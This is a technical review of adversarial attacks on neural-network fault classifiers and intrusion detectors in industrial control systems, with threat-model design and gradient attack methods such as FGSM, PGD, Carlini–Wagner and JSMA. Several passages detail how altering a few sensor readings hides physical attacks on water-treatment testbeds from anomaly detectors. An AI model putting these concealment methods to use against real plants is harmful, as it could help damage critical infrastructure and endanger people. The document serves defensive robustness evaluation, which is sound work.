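# Adversarial training, Gaussian data augmentation and feature squeezing as defences for deep learning in industrial control systems

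## Neural networks on plant sensor data and how they are misled

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the sensors, actuators, controllers and supervisory computers that run a physical process, such as water treatment or chemical production. Engineers use neural networks in these systems to diagnose faults, detect intrusions, or estimate quantities that no instrument measures directly. An attacker who can slightly alter the sensor readings can choose changes that make a network give a wrong answer while the readings still look ordinary. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

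Adversarial training defends a model by generating adversarial examples against it as it learns and adding them to the training data. Gaussian data augmentation trains the model on extra copies of the data with normally distributed random noise added. Feature squeezing reduces the precision or detail of the inputs, which either removes small adversarial changes or exposes them when the model's predictions on the original and squeezed inputs are compared. Researchers developed all three defences mainly on images. *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the vast majority of work on adversarial examples was also on images. Plant readings come in sequence and obey physical laws, so results on images may not carry over to them.

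### From the sensor to the model

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), is a small working plant that produces about five gallons of filtered water a minute. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) describe its wiring in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*. In the first stage, an instrument measures the water level in a tank and sends the reading over a local network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches that stage's pumps and valves. A second network links the six PLCs to the supervisory control and data acquisition system (SCADA), which monitors the whole plant, and a server called the historian logs every value once a second.

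A monitoring model usually sits at the end of this chain. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026) assumes that SCADA collects process data passively and feeds them to the model at a fixed interval.

An attacker could alter the reading on any of these links, and which machines receive the false value depends on the link. If the false value reaches the PLC, it affects the physical process. Goh and colleagues raised the reported level of another SWaT tank to 1,100 mm for seven minutes. The PLC responded to the apparent surplus by running a pump, and the real level fell below its low mark. If the attacker alters only what SCADA receives, the PLC keeps acting on true values while the operators and the model get false ones.

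An attacker can also send different false readings to the PLC and the detection model at the same time. *The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated attack in which one PLC receives a false tank level of 0.5 m, keeps two pumps running for 60 hours and floods the tank, while a second manipulation subtracts the surge from the level that SCADA receives. Misleading the model requires only the false SCADA reading, but an attacker who wants physical damage must also deceive the PLC.

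### Three kinds of model

A fault classifier learns from labelled examples to identify which fault, if any, a process has. Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, trained three on data from a simulated chemical plant. Each takes a block of recent sensor readings and scores each possible state, and the highest-scoring state is the diagnosis. The three had quite different architectures and between 150,000 and 3.5 million parameters, yet all scored close to 90% on unaltered data.

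This approach needs labelled examples, which are scarce for attacks because few plants have a stock of recorded ones. Anomaly detectors avoid this problem by learning only what normal operation looks like. One type predicts the next readings from the previous ones and uses the residual, the difference between prediction and measurement, to indicate how unusual the plant's behaviour is. Zizzo and colleagues built one for the first stage of SWaT from a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network for sequences. The other type reconstructs its input, as an autoencoder does by compressing a block of readings and then trying to restore it. Because the autoencoder is trained only on normal data, it should restore abnormal data badly.

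*Towards the Automation of a Chemical Sulphonation Process with Machine Learning* (2020) describes soft sensors, also called virtual sensors, as predictive software models that use measured process data, mostly to estimate variables related to product quality. They can also replace a physical sensor while someone repairs it. According to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), a soft sensor that performs consistently well online is then used as a measuring device in a control loop. Unlike a wrong diagnosis, a wrong estimate then moves a valve without any operator having read it.

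### Windows, standardisation and the alarm threshold

It is hard to tell from a single snapshot of a plant where the process is heading, so most of these models take a window of consecutive readings as one input. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used windows of 32 time steps of 52 variables, or 1,664 numbers. *Extended Tennessee Eastman Reference Data*, which describes the extended simulation that produced their data, gives a sampling interval of three minutes, so each window covers about an hour and a half. The window slides forward one step at a time, so each reading appears in 32 successive windows. Anyone who alters a reading alters it in all of them, a restriction that doesn't apply to separate photographs.

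The variables also have different units. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) lists reactor pressure in kilopascals, temperatures in degrees Celsius and tank levels in per cent. Without rescaling, the variables with large values would dominate training. Standardisation subtracts the sensor's mean from each reading and divides the result by the sensor's standard deviation. Attack sizes are then also measured in standard deviations. If a thermometer's readings have a standard deviation of 2 °C, a perturbation budget (ε, the largest change allowed to any one reading) of 0.1 permits a change of 0.2 °C.

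Studies scale attack budgets differently, which can make comparisons between them misleading. In one of their attacks, Ghosh and colleagues set the budget as a fraction of the distance between a sensor's lowest and highest values. For a sensor that ranges over six standard deviations, a budget of 0.1 on that scale equals 0.6 standard deviations.

Anomaly detectors need one more setting, the threshold at which a residual or a reconstruction error becomes an alarm. Zizzo and colleagues did not compare each residual with a limit directly. They kept a running total,

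C_t = C_{t−1} + max(0, r_t − μ − σ),

where r_t is the residual at time t, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the residuals on training data. Ordinary errors add nothing, while a persistent excess builds up until it crosses the limit. A mirror-image total catches readings that stay too low. For the flow sensor they set the limits at 1.5 and −3.78, which would have produced two false alarms on the training data.

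Lower limits catch more attacks but raise more false alarms. Weighing the two is a judgement that scoring rules can hide. In the competition that Taormina and colleagues ran, half of the score rewarded speed of detection and half rewarded correct classification, so a detector that reported an attack at every moment would have earned 0.75 out of 1. The organisers intended this because they judged a missed attack to be worse than a false alarm, though an operator who faces many alarms might disagree.

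### What counts as an adversarial example

Write x for a window of readings, f(x) for the classifier's diagnosis and x′ for the altered window. In the definition that Pozdnyakov and colleagues use, x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The first condition requires the diagnosis to change, and the second limits how much the input is altered. Because the definition compares the new output with the old output rather than with the true label, evaluations usually also report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

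The symbol ‖ ‖∞, the L∞ norm, stands for the largest change to any single number in the window. Two other common measures are L0, which counts how many numbers changed, and L2, the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ and L0 can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. Shifting all 1,664 numbers in a window by 0.1 standard deviations gives an L∞ of 0.1, an L0 of 1,664 and an L2 of about 4.1. Shifting one number by 4.1 standard deviations gives about the same L2, but L0 drops to 1 and L∞ rises to 4.1, a jump that an operator would probably notice on a chart.

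Zizzo and colleagues doubt that these norms are as meaningful for a plant as they are for images. They consider L0 the most realistic because an attacker controls only a certain number of channels. Physical limits on the process restrict the attacker further.

The first condition is different for the other two kinds of model. For an anomaly detector, the original window scores above the alarm threshold and the altered one below it, or the reverse if the attacker wants to overwhelm the operators with false alarms. A soft sensor has no classes, so the measure is how far a change within the budget can shift its estimate.

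The simplest of Pozdnyakov and colleagues' classifiers correctly diagnosed 89% of unaltered windows of sensor data. Moving every reading up or down at random by 0.03 standard deviations lowered its accuracy to 88%, while moving every reading by the same amount in the direction that most increased the model's error lowered it to 54%. The damage came from the choice of directions, so a model's tolerance of random sensor noise is poor evidence of its resistance to an attacker.

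The soft sensor case comes from a car part, not a plant. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020) allowed changes of 1% to each entry of one sensor's time series and 0.1% to a second sensor's reading, based on the sensors' normal noise. With these changes, the mean relative error of the estimate rose from 6.61% to 43.88%. A version trained with noisy examples did only somewhat better: its error rose from 6.79% to 33.38%.

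To fool the anomaly detector, Zizzo and colleagues started with a recorded attack that overflows a SWaT tank and that their LSTM had caught. They optimised the actuator values sent to the detector until its predictions matched the overflowing tank and the running totals stayed below the limits. This is an adversarial example in a looser sense than the formula, since the altered values could change by large amounts. The method also assumes that the attacker knows both the detector and the plant perfectly, which the researchers acknowledge is a very strong assumption.

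Checking more variables may make it harder for an attacker to evade a detector and still cause harm. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) reports an example, again on SWaT, in which an optimised false level reading got past a forecasting network and would still have drained the tank. Once the network checked one additional variable, the same optimisation produced a reading that passed as normal but would no longer have drained the tank. This is one attack on one detector, so it is more a hint about detector design than a result to rely on.

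### What the attacker knows, and when the attack happens

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters and any defence, and can compute exactly how each input affects the output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker knows more than a black-box attacker but less than a white-box attacker.

Labels such as "black-box" don't fully specify what an attacker knows about a plant. Zizzo and colleagues add knowledge of the process itself, because an attacker who cannot predict how the tank will respond can only optimise one time step ahead. Ghosh and colleagues point to knowledge of the preprocessing. Some earlier studies gave the attacker the type of model and the exact window length, whereas the attacker in their own black-box tests has to estimate the window length from the detector's behaviour. Two papers that both use the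 term "black-box" may therefore assume attackers with quite different knowledge.

An attacker can also mislead a network whose internals are secret. Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained a substitute network on the inputs and outputs of their classifier, used the substitute to compute changes to the sensor data, and applied those changes to the original classifier's inputs. With changes of 0.03 standard deviations, this transfer attack lowered accuracy to 54%, the same as an attack with full access to the classifier.

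These are all evasion attacks, which change the inputs to a trained model but not its training data. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data, and they are a practical concern in plants. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* explains that operators often retrain detectors on recent operating data to keep up with drifting signals, and that false readings in this data can train a detector to accept a later attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026), a review of 50 studies, identifies this combination of falsified live readings and corrupted training as under-explored. Most research on control systems concerns evasion, according to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026). The three defences also address evasion, and they assume that the original training data has not been corrupted.

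### The data sets

Four data sets recur in this literature. One is the Tennessee Eastman Process (TEP), a simulated chemical plant that Eastman Chemical Company released in 1993. The plant has a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper. *SensorSCAN* (2022) divides its 52 variables into 22 continuous measurements, 19 sampled measurements that arrive with a delay, and 11 variables that the controller sets. The original data set has 20 faults, including step changes, slow drift and sticking valves. The extended version has 28, and *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (2023) reports that it contains 84,000 single-fault simulations. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used 100 runs per fault.

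SWaT and the Water Distribution testbed (WADI) are both physical installations at SUTD. BATADAL, named after a competition, simulates a medium-sized water network based on a real one.

| Data set | Origin | Variables | Size | Faults or attacks | Share of attack data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEP, extended | Simulation | 52 | 500 runs per fault in each of 6 operating modes; 100 hours per run | 28 fault types | None |
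| SWaT (2015) | Testbed | 51 | 11 days, one sample a second; 946,722 samples | 36 or 41 attacks over 4 days | About 6% |
| WADI | Testbed | 123 | 16 days | 15 attacks over 2 days | At most 2 days in 16 |
| BATADAL | Simulation | 43 | Hourly data: one year without attacks, about six months with attacks, and a test set | 7 attacks in training data, 7 in the test set | About 12% of the six months |

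Sources differ on some of these figures. Goh and colleagues report 36 attacks on SWaT, while SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page lists 41. Ghosh and colleagues class 12% of SWaT samples as attacks because they use only 449,920 samples; the same 54,584 attack samples make up about 6% of the full recording. For BATADAL, they list 4,178 data points, 435 of them attacks. The total matches the six-month training set, in which Taormina and colleagues count 492 hours of attack. The organisers only partly disclosed some of those attacks, which may explain why the attack counts differ.

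The "normal" data also need checking before training. SWaT started with empty tanks and took five to six hours to settle. WADI was unstable at times, and SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page has a revised file without the affected readings. Two studies that name WADI may therefore have used different training data.

None of the four datasets contains adversarial examples. The faults in TEP are ordinary malfunctions, and the attacks in the water data manipulate the plant but are not tailored to any particular neural network. To evaluate a defence, researchers must compute adversarial changes against the model being tested and add them to the recordings.

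## Stating what an attacker can change

A threat model is a written description of the attacker that a defence has to withstand. For a model that reads plant sensors, it covers the attacker's goal and knowledge, which sensors the attacker can alter, by how much and for how long. Evaluators should write it before they choose a defence. Robust accuracy is meaningless without a stated attacker, and someone who picks the attacker after seeing the results can easily pick one that the defence stops.

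### Goal and knowledge

Ghosh and colleagues distinguish two attacker goals, hiding a real attack and flooding operators with false alarms. Each needs its own test. Recall, the share of attack readings that the detector flags, measures resistance to hiding. The false-alarm rate on normal readings measures resistance to flooding. Overall accuracy can mask a failure to detect attacks, because about 88% of the SWaT samples they use are normal and a detector that never raises an alarm would still score about 88%.

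The goal also needs a criterion for success. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020) tried to hide the attacks recorded in the SWaT data set. They counted an attack as hidden only if the detector raised no alert from start to finish. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) measured how far recall fell. If recall falls to 0.12, the detector still flags about one attack reading in eight, and a single alert may be enough to make an operator look.

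An attacker who targets a fault classifier may hide a fault, invent one or swap one diagnosis for another. The condition f(x′) ≠ f(x) is met equally in all three cases, but a swap between two faults with the same remedy does little harm, so the evaluator should say which changes matter.

A threat model should also state which components receive the false readings. If the PLC receives the same false values as the detector, the attacker needs values that both fool the detector and cause the damage. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* reports finding no such values for some SWaT attacks, even against a network that checked only one variable. The study tried only the attacks in the data set and used its own model to predict the plant's response, so it doesn't rule out such values.

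Papers use "black-box" for attackers with different levels of knowledge. Erba and colleagues separate the attacker's knowledge of the data from their knowledge of the detector. Their black-box attacker knows only that the detector uses deep learning, and never submits trial inputs because these could set off the alarm. Ghosh and colleagues' black-box attacker submits trial inputs and sees whether each one triggers an alert. Zizzo and colleagues' black-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the method for setting thresholds, but not the trained parameters. When they replayed their successful attacks against a newly trained detector, 18 of 23 still worked on continuous sensors, and 15 of 27 still worked when the detector also monitored pumps and valves. A threat model should therefore list each thing the attacker knows, including whether they know the defence.

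### From ε to physical units

A budget in standard deviations tells a plant engineer very little. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of sensor j gives the largest change in that sensor's own units:

Δ_j = ε × σ_j.

Suppose a tank's level has a standard deviation of 40 mm. A budget of ε = 0.1 permits a shift of 4 mm, and the 0.03 that Pozdnyakov and colleagues used permits 1.2 mm. If the gauge is accurate to ±5 mm, both shifts are within its error. An operator would be unlikely to notice either on a chart. A model that changes its diagnosis over a 4 mm shift may also be unreliable without an attacker, since recalibrating the gauge could move the reading just as far.

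A shift within the instrument's error can sometimes be detected. Suppose the gauge has independent random errors with a standard deviation of 4 mm. The average of 32 readings then has a standard error of 4/√32, or about 0.7 mm, so comparing that average with an accurate second gauge would reveal a constant 4 mm shift. Averaging doesn't remove a calibration offset, however, so a shift of the same size could be mistaken for one.

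It is less obvious why an attacker would stop at 4 mm, since someone who controls a reading can send any value. In image research, a small ε usually represents a change that a person can't see. In a plant, a small ε is justified only if some check, such as a comparison with a second gauge, would catch a larger change. Without such a check, the attacker has no reason to keep the changes small, and it would make more sense to limit the number of sensors the attacker can alter but not the size of the changes.

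### A separate budget for each sensor

A single budget in raw units clearly fails, because the sensors measure different quantities. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by giving each sensor a budget in proportion to its range:

ε_j = α × (maximum of sensor j − minimum of sensor j).

The coefficient α is 0.01 for every sensor, so no reading moves by more than 1% of its range.

Standardisation also puts the sensors on a common scale, but the same number of standard deviations can mean very different things for different sensors. The figures below are invented to show this.

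| Sensor | Standard deviation | Range | Instrument accuracy | Change at ε = 0.1 | Change at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 40 mm | 240 mm | ±5 mm | 4 mm | 2.4 mm |
| Reactor temperature | 0.2 °C | 2 °C | ±0.5 °C | 0.02 °C | 0.02 °C |
| Pump flow | 1.5 m³/h | 3.2 m³/h | ±0.05 m³/h | 0.15 m³/h | 0.032 m³/h |

The controller holds the reactor temperature almost constant, so its standard deviation is small and ε = 0.1 permits a change of only one twenty-fifth of the thermometer's error. The flow jumps whenever the pump switches, so its standard deviation is large and the same ε permits a change of three times the flowmeter's error. Using one ε for all sensors would therefore test the flow reading much harder than the temperature reading.

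The range rule brings the flow back within the instrument's error but does not help with the temperature. It also depends on only two readings, the highest and the lowest. SWaT started with empty tanks, for example, so including the start-up data would widen the range of the level sensors. Ghosh and colleagues limit this problem by recalculating the budget for each batch of consecutive readings, but a sensor whose readings barely change during a batch gets almost no budget. Where the instruments' accuracy is known, it is a sensible minimum for the budget. The fuel-injection study in the previous section similarly based its budgets on the sensors' normal noise.

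### Constraints that images lack

An attacker can change one pixel without regard to its neighbours. Plant readings have to be consistent with each other and with what came before. Ghosh and colleagues write three of these restrictions as conditions on δ_t, the changes that the attacker makes to all the sensors at time t:

x_t + δ_t ∈ P(x_t)

‖δ_{t+1} − δ_t‖₂ < 2τ

δ_t^(w) = δ_t^(w′) whenever windows w and w′ both contain time t.

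In the first condition, P(x_t) is the set of physically valid readings. For example, a reading can't put a tank's level below empty or go beyond the gauge's scale. In practice, the evaluator computes the change and then clips any reading outside the valid range.

The second condition uses τ to limit how abruptly the changes can vary. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a thermometer that jumps from 10 to 50 units in one time step, which would probably trigger a safety mechanism. They enforce the condition by keeping ε below τ, because a change that swings from +ε to −ε moves by 2ε. This works for each sensor separately, but across all 51 SWaT variables the L2 norm of such a swing could reach 2ε√51, or about 14ε, so the condition as written needs a smaller ε.

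Even for one sensor, the limit is loose. With a 4 mm budget, the altered level reading could zigzag by 8 mm from one second to the next. If the tank has a cross-section of 1 m² and water flows in at one litre a second, the true level rises by only 1 mm a second. A limit based on the plant's actual rates of change would exclude the zigzag.

The third condition is that a reading shared by overlapping windows must have the same value in each, because the attacker can send it only once. An evaluator who attacks every window separately may give the same reading several different values. This simulates an attacker stronger than any real one, so the measured robust accuracy will tend to be too low. The evaluator can avoid this by computing one set of changes for the whole recording and then cutting the changed recording into windows.

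Correlations between sensors are harder to express. If more water flows into a tank and the outflow stays the same, the level should rise, and a false level that falls instead would look suspicious. Ghosh and colleagues don't model the physics. They measure which sensors rise and fall together in the data, then shift those in the same direction and shift sensors that move oppositely in opposite directions. This is only an approximation, because the level depends on all the water that has flowed in and out, not just the current flow:

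h_{t+1} − h_t = (q_in − q_out) × Δt / A,

where h is the level, q_in and q_out are the flows, Δt is the time step and A is the tank's cross-section. A constant 4 mm shift in h breaks this equation only when it begins and ends. If the attacker phases it in slowly, a check on the water balance may miss it altogether.

Pumps and valves have discrete states, so small changes to them make no sense. A signal that is either 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so switching it changes it by at least two standard deviations. An attack limited to smaller changes therefore leaves such signals as they were, provided the evaluator rounds the altered values back to valid states. Related readings also have to agree. For example, Erba and colleagues note that a pump's speed must read zero when the pump is off. Ghosh and colleagues don't let the attacker alter actuator states at all, partly because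 the actuators carry out the physical attack.

The attacker also has to keep altering readings for as long as the physical attack lasts, and can't change a reading once the detector has received it. Zizzo and colleagues began altering readings up to 400 seconds before the physical attack to help hide its start. The attacker also has to compute each change quickly enough. Erba and colleagues' white-box method took an average of 0.60 seconds per time step on WADI, which records once a second, but the standard deviation was 0.41 seconds, so some steps probably took longer than a second. Their black-box method, which uses a network trained in advance, took about 5 milliseconds.

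### How few sensors are enough

Zizzo and colleagues limited how many sensors the attacker could alter, but not how much each reading could change. Their detector was a four-layer LSTM that predicted the next SWaT readings. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector and an accurate model of the plant, but couldn't predict random sensor noise. For each attack, the researchers added one altered sensor at a time until the alerts stopped, then removed any that were no longer needed.

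Merging two back-to-back pairs among the 36 SWaT attacks left 34. In one version, the detector monitored 12 continuous sensors and detected 24 attacks. The adversarial changes hid 23 of these, altering an average of 2.87 sensors. In the other version, it monitored 26 sensors and actuators and detected 29 attacks, of which the changes hid 27 with an average of 3.74 alterations. Unpredictable sensor noise caused all three failures to hide an attack.

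Individual attacks varied widely around the averages. On the continuous sensors, ten attacks needed only one altered sensor and another seven needed two, while the three hardest needed eight, nine and ten. One attack meant to drain a tank set off alerts on four sensors, but altering a single level reading silenced all four. The LSTM uses every reading to predict every other, so a false level reading can also move its predictions for the flow sensors closer to their actual readings. The search did not try every combination of sensors, so some attacks might need even fewer.

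Replaying old data worked much worse. When the attacker substituted readings from the same time on an earlier day, they had to replace an average of 10.26 of the 26 signals to hide an attack. Replaying only the continuous sensors hid just two attacks.

Erba and colleagues found the same weakness in replay with a different detector, an autoencoder that raises an alarm when its average reconstruction error stays too high. They tested it on 43 variables from a re-created version of BATADAL and 82 from WADI. On BATADAL, replaying only some of the sensors increased the number of alarms, because the old readings no longer matched the current ones. Replay became effective only when the attacker controlled at least 40 of the 43 variables.

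Their own methods adjusted the false readings to fit the rest of the plant. On WADI, the white-box method lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering four of the 82 sensors. Those four were close to the attacker's best choice, so the researchers also tried limiting the attacker to the sensors connected to one PLC, a restriction based on the plant's layout.

| Attacker limited to one PLC's sensors | Recall on BATADAL | Recall on WADI |
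|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| White-box method | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Black-box method, attacker sees all sensors | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Black-box method, attacker sees only that PLC's sensors | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The effect of an attack therefore depends on what the attacker can see as well as what they can alter, though even the most restricted attacker lowered recall by about a third. The black-box method reduced recall to 0.24 with only 16 hours of normal WADI readings and control of every sensor.

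Erba and colleagues also ran their methods live on the WADI testbed. The detector caught four of five physical manipulations when the readings were genuine and none when either method altered them. However, the attacker in these trials could change every sensor, and both methods could change a reading by a large amount. The white-box method could set a reading to any value within the sensor's normal range, so these results are weak evidence about resistance to changes of a few millimetres.

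In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) attacked fault classifiers by altering a single variable. Their black-box method also chose the variable so that the altered samples would not stand out in a simplified plot of the data. They tested several classifiers on the Tennessee Eastman chemical process and on a data set of steel-plate faults. Compared with a leading white-box attack that alters every variable, the one-variable attack succeeded almost as often on the chemical process and more often on the steel plates.

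That comparison covers success rates, not the size of the changes, so it doesn't show that one variable is as easy to defend as fifty. Zhuo and colleagues also propose a form of adversarial training, which they report defends against their attack and improves the classifiers' accuracy.

A model that withstands a small change to every sensor may fail against a large change to a few, and vice versa. An evaluator should test both unless the plant's design rules one out.

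### A completed threat model

The example below uses the invented sensors from the first table. The numbers should be replaced with those of the actual plant.

The model under test is an anomaly detector that receives readings from SCADA every second and examines overlapping 60-second windows. The attacker wants to hide a physical attack on the tank and succeeds if the detector raises no alert during that attack. They know the detector's architecture, parameters, alarm threshold and defence, and have an accurate model of the process, but cannot predict sensor noise. They can see every reading that SCADA receives and can alter the detector's copy of the tank level, reactor temperature and pump flow, but the PLC still receives the true values. They cannot alter any other sensor reading or the reported state of any pump or valve. No change exceeds 1% of the sensor's normal operating range, excluding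 start-up: 2.4 mm for the level, 0.02 °C for the temperature and 0.032 m³/h for the flow. The changes may begin 100 seconds before the physical attack and continue until it ends. Altered readings must stay within each instrument's scale and agree with the reported pump state, and the shift in the tank level can vary by at most 1 mm per second. The attacker cannot revise a reading after sending it, so it has the same value in every window that contains it. Evaluators repeat the test at 2% and 5% of the range, then let the attacker alter any one of the three sensors by any amount within its scale, with no limit on how fast the shift varies. For each test, they report the number of attacks hidden completely, the detector's recall and its false-alarm rate on unaltered data.

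## Building gradient attacks to test a sensor model

Once a threat model sets the limits, the evaluator has to find the most damaging changes within them. A window contains 1,664 numbers, so trying every combination is impossible. Gradient attacks use the model itself to narrow the search. During training, backpropagation computes how the loss, a measure of the model's error, varies with each parameter. A gradient attack holds the parameters fixed and instead computes how the loss varies with each reading. This gives the gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), where θ is the set of parameters, x is the window and y is the correct diagnosis. A positive entry means that raising that reading increases the error.

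### One step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every reading by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

This version is untargeted, so any wrong diagnosis counts as a success. To aim for a particular diagnosis t, the evaluator replaces y with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

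A linear score shows why such small changes can do so much. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 1,664 readings by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. With ε = 0.03, FGSM moves each reading in the direction that its weight favours, so every term pushes the score the same way:

1,664 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.50.

Random noise of ±0.03 changes each term by the same amount, but the signs are random and the changes mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the total is

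√1,664 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.012.

The ratio between the two is √1,664, or about 41. If a shift of 0.25 would change the diagnosis, FGSM can produce it with half its budget, while random noise would produce it only in a 20-standard-deviation event. This helps explain why Pozdnyakov and colleagues' classifier coped with random changes but not with deliberately chosen ones. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so longer windows and extra sensors increase it.

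Plant constraints reduce this advantage. If the attacker has to hold each sensor's offset constant for all 32 time steps, and the signs of the weights are random, the best offsets move the score by only about 0.07 on average. This is still nearly six times the standard deviation of the noise.

FGSM finds the exact worst-case change for a linear model such as logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for it to work on them too. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions. One large step can therefore miss changes that several smaller steps would find. FGSM is a good first check because it needs only one gradient computation and can reveal a serious weakness, but passing it is weak evidence of robustness.

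### Many steps: BIM and PGD

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point within the budget:

x⁰ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn uniformly from (−ε, ε)

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵏ, y))).

The projection Π returns the window to the nearest point within the budget. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists projection as a second difference from BIM, which clips the result instead. Under an L∞ budget the two operations are identical, because both move any reading that has changed by more than ε back to the edge of its range. Under an L2 budget, projection shrinks the whole change until its length is within the budget.

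The step size α and the number of steps have to suit the budget ε. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.005, a reading needs six steps to move from its original value to the edge of the allowed range, and 12 to cross from one edge to the other. Twelve steps is a bare minimum, because the best direction can change along the way. If the steps are too large, the readings can jump back and forth between the edges without settling.

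Different starting points can lead to different results, so evaluators run PGD several times on each window and count the window as robust only if every run fails. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that rare, much worse points might exist. This evidence comes from images, so an evaluator should check whether it holds for the plant model. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that restarts help especially against models trained for robustness. Testing from a single start could therefore overstate the defended model's robustness relative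 to an undefended one.

The number of attack steps needs a similar check. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) compared 100 steps with 1,000 on two image data sets and found that robust accuracy was only marginally lower with 1,000. If doubling the steps on a plant model still lowers its accuracy noticeably, the attack has not converged.

PGD is the right main test for an attacker who can alter many sensors by a small amount each.

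### The smallest change: DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner

DeepFool doesn't need a budget. It searches for the smallest change that alters the diagnosis:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

For a linear score s(x) with weights w and a decision boundary at zero, the exact answer is

δ = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

In the 1,664-input example, a window that scores 0.25 above the boundary needs a change of about 0.015 standard deviations in every reading to reach it, or an L2 distance of 0.61. A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool treats it as flat near the current point, moves to the estimated boundary and repeats until the diagnosis changes.

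The method gives a distance for each window, which is useful for comparing models before choosing a perturbation budget. It counts any change in diagnosis as a success, so it is the wrong test for an attacker who needs the model to classify the data as normal operation.

The Carlini–Wagner attack can aim for a chosen diagnosis t. Its L2 version solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ),

g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

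Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for diagnosis i before it converts the scores to probabilities. The function g falls as the score for diagnosis t rises relative to the highest other score, and c sets the weight of g relative to keeping the change small. The margin κ sets how far t's score must exceed the others. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that at κ = 0, any slight further change may undo the misclassification. Sensor noise could easily do this in a plant, so an evaluator should also try a positive κ.

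The image version keeps pixels between 0 and 1 by writing each as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimising v, a formula that *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reproduces. Standardised sensor readings need their own limits. For a reading with valid values between a and b, the equivalent is

x′ = a + (b − a) · (tanh(v) + 1) / 2.

The attack also has L∞ and L0 versions. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), the L∞ version penalises changes above a limit and lowers that limit until no solution remains, while the L0 version freezes the least important inputs until the attack fails.

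The Carlini–Wagner attack is a good choice for estimating the smallest harmful change and for testing models so confident that the usual loss has almost no gradient. It takes much more computation than PGD because it needs many iterations and a search over c.

### A few readings: JSMA

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) limits how many inputs change. It computes the derivative of every output with respect to every input, then scores each input i by how much raising it favours the target t over the other diagnoses. Writing Fⱼ for the model's output for diagnosis j, the score is

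Sᵢ = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

if the first derivative is positive and the sum is negative, and zero otherwise. The attack changes the inputs with the highest scores, recomputes the scores and continues until the diagnosis changes or it reaches its limit.

This suits an attacker who controls a few sensors but can change them a lot. But each sensor supplies 32 inputs to a window, so ten altered inputs could come from one sensor or from ten. Altering ten sensors is much harder for an attacker than altering ten consecutive readings from one. The evaluator can add up the scores for each sensor and select whole sensors.

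The original Carlini–Wagner paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), compares these methods on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photographs). The figures below are for its average case.

| Measure | Attack | Mean change, MNIST | Success | Mean change, CIFAR | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 100% | 13 | 100% |
| L0 | JSMA, better of two versions | 45 | 100% | 58 | 100% |
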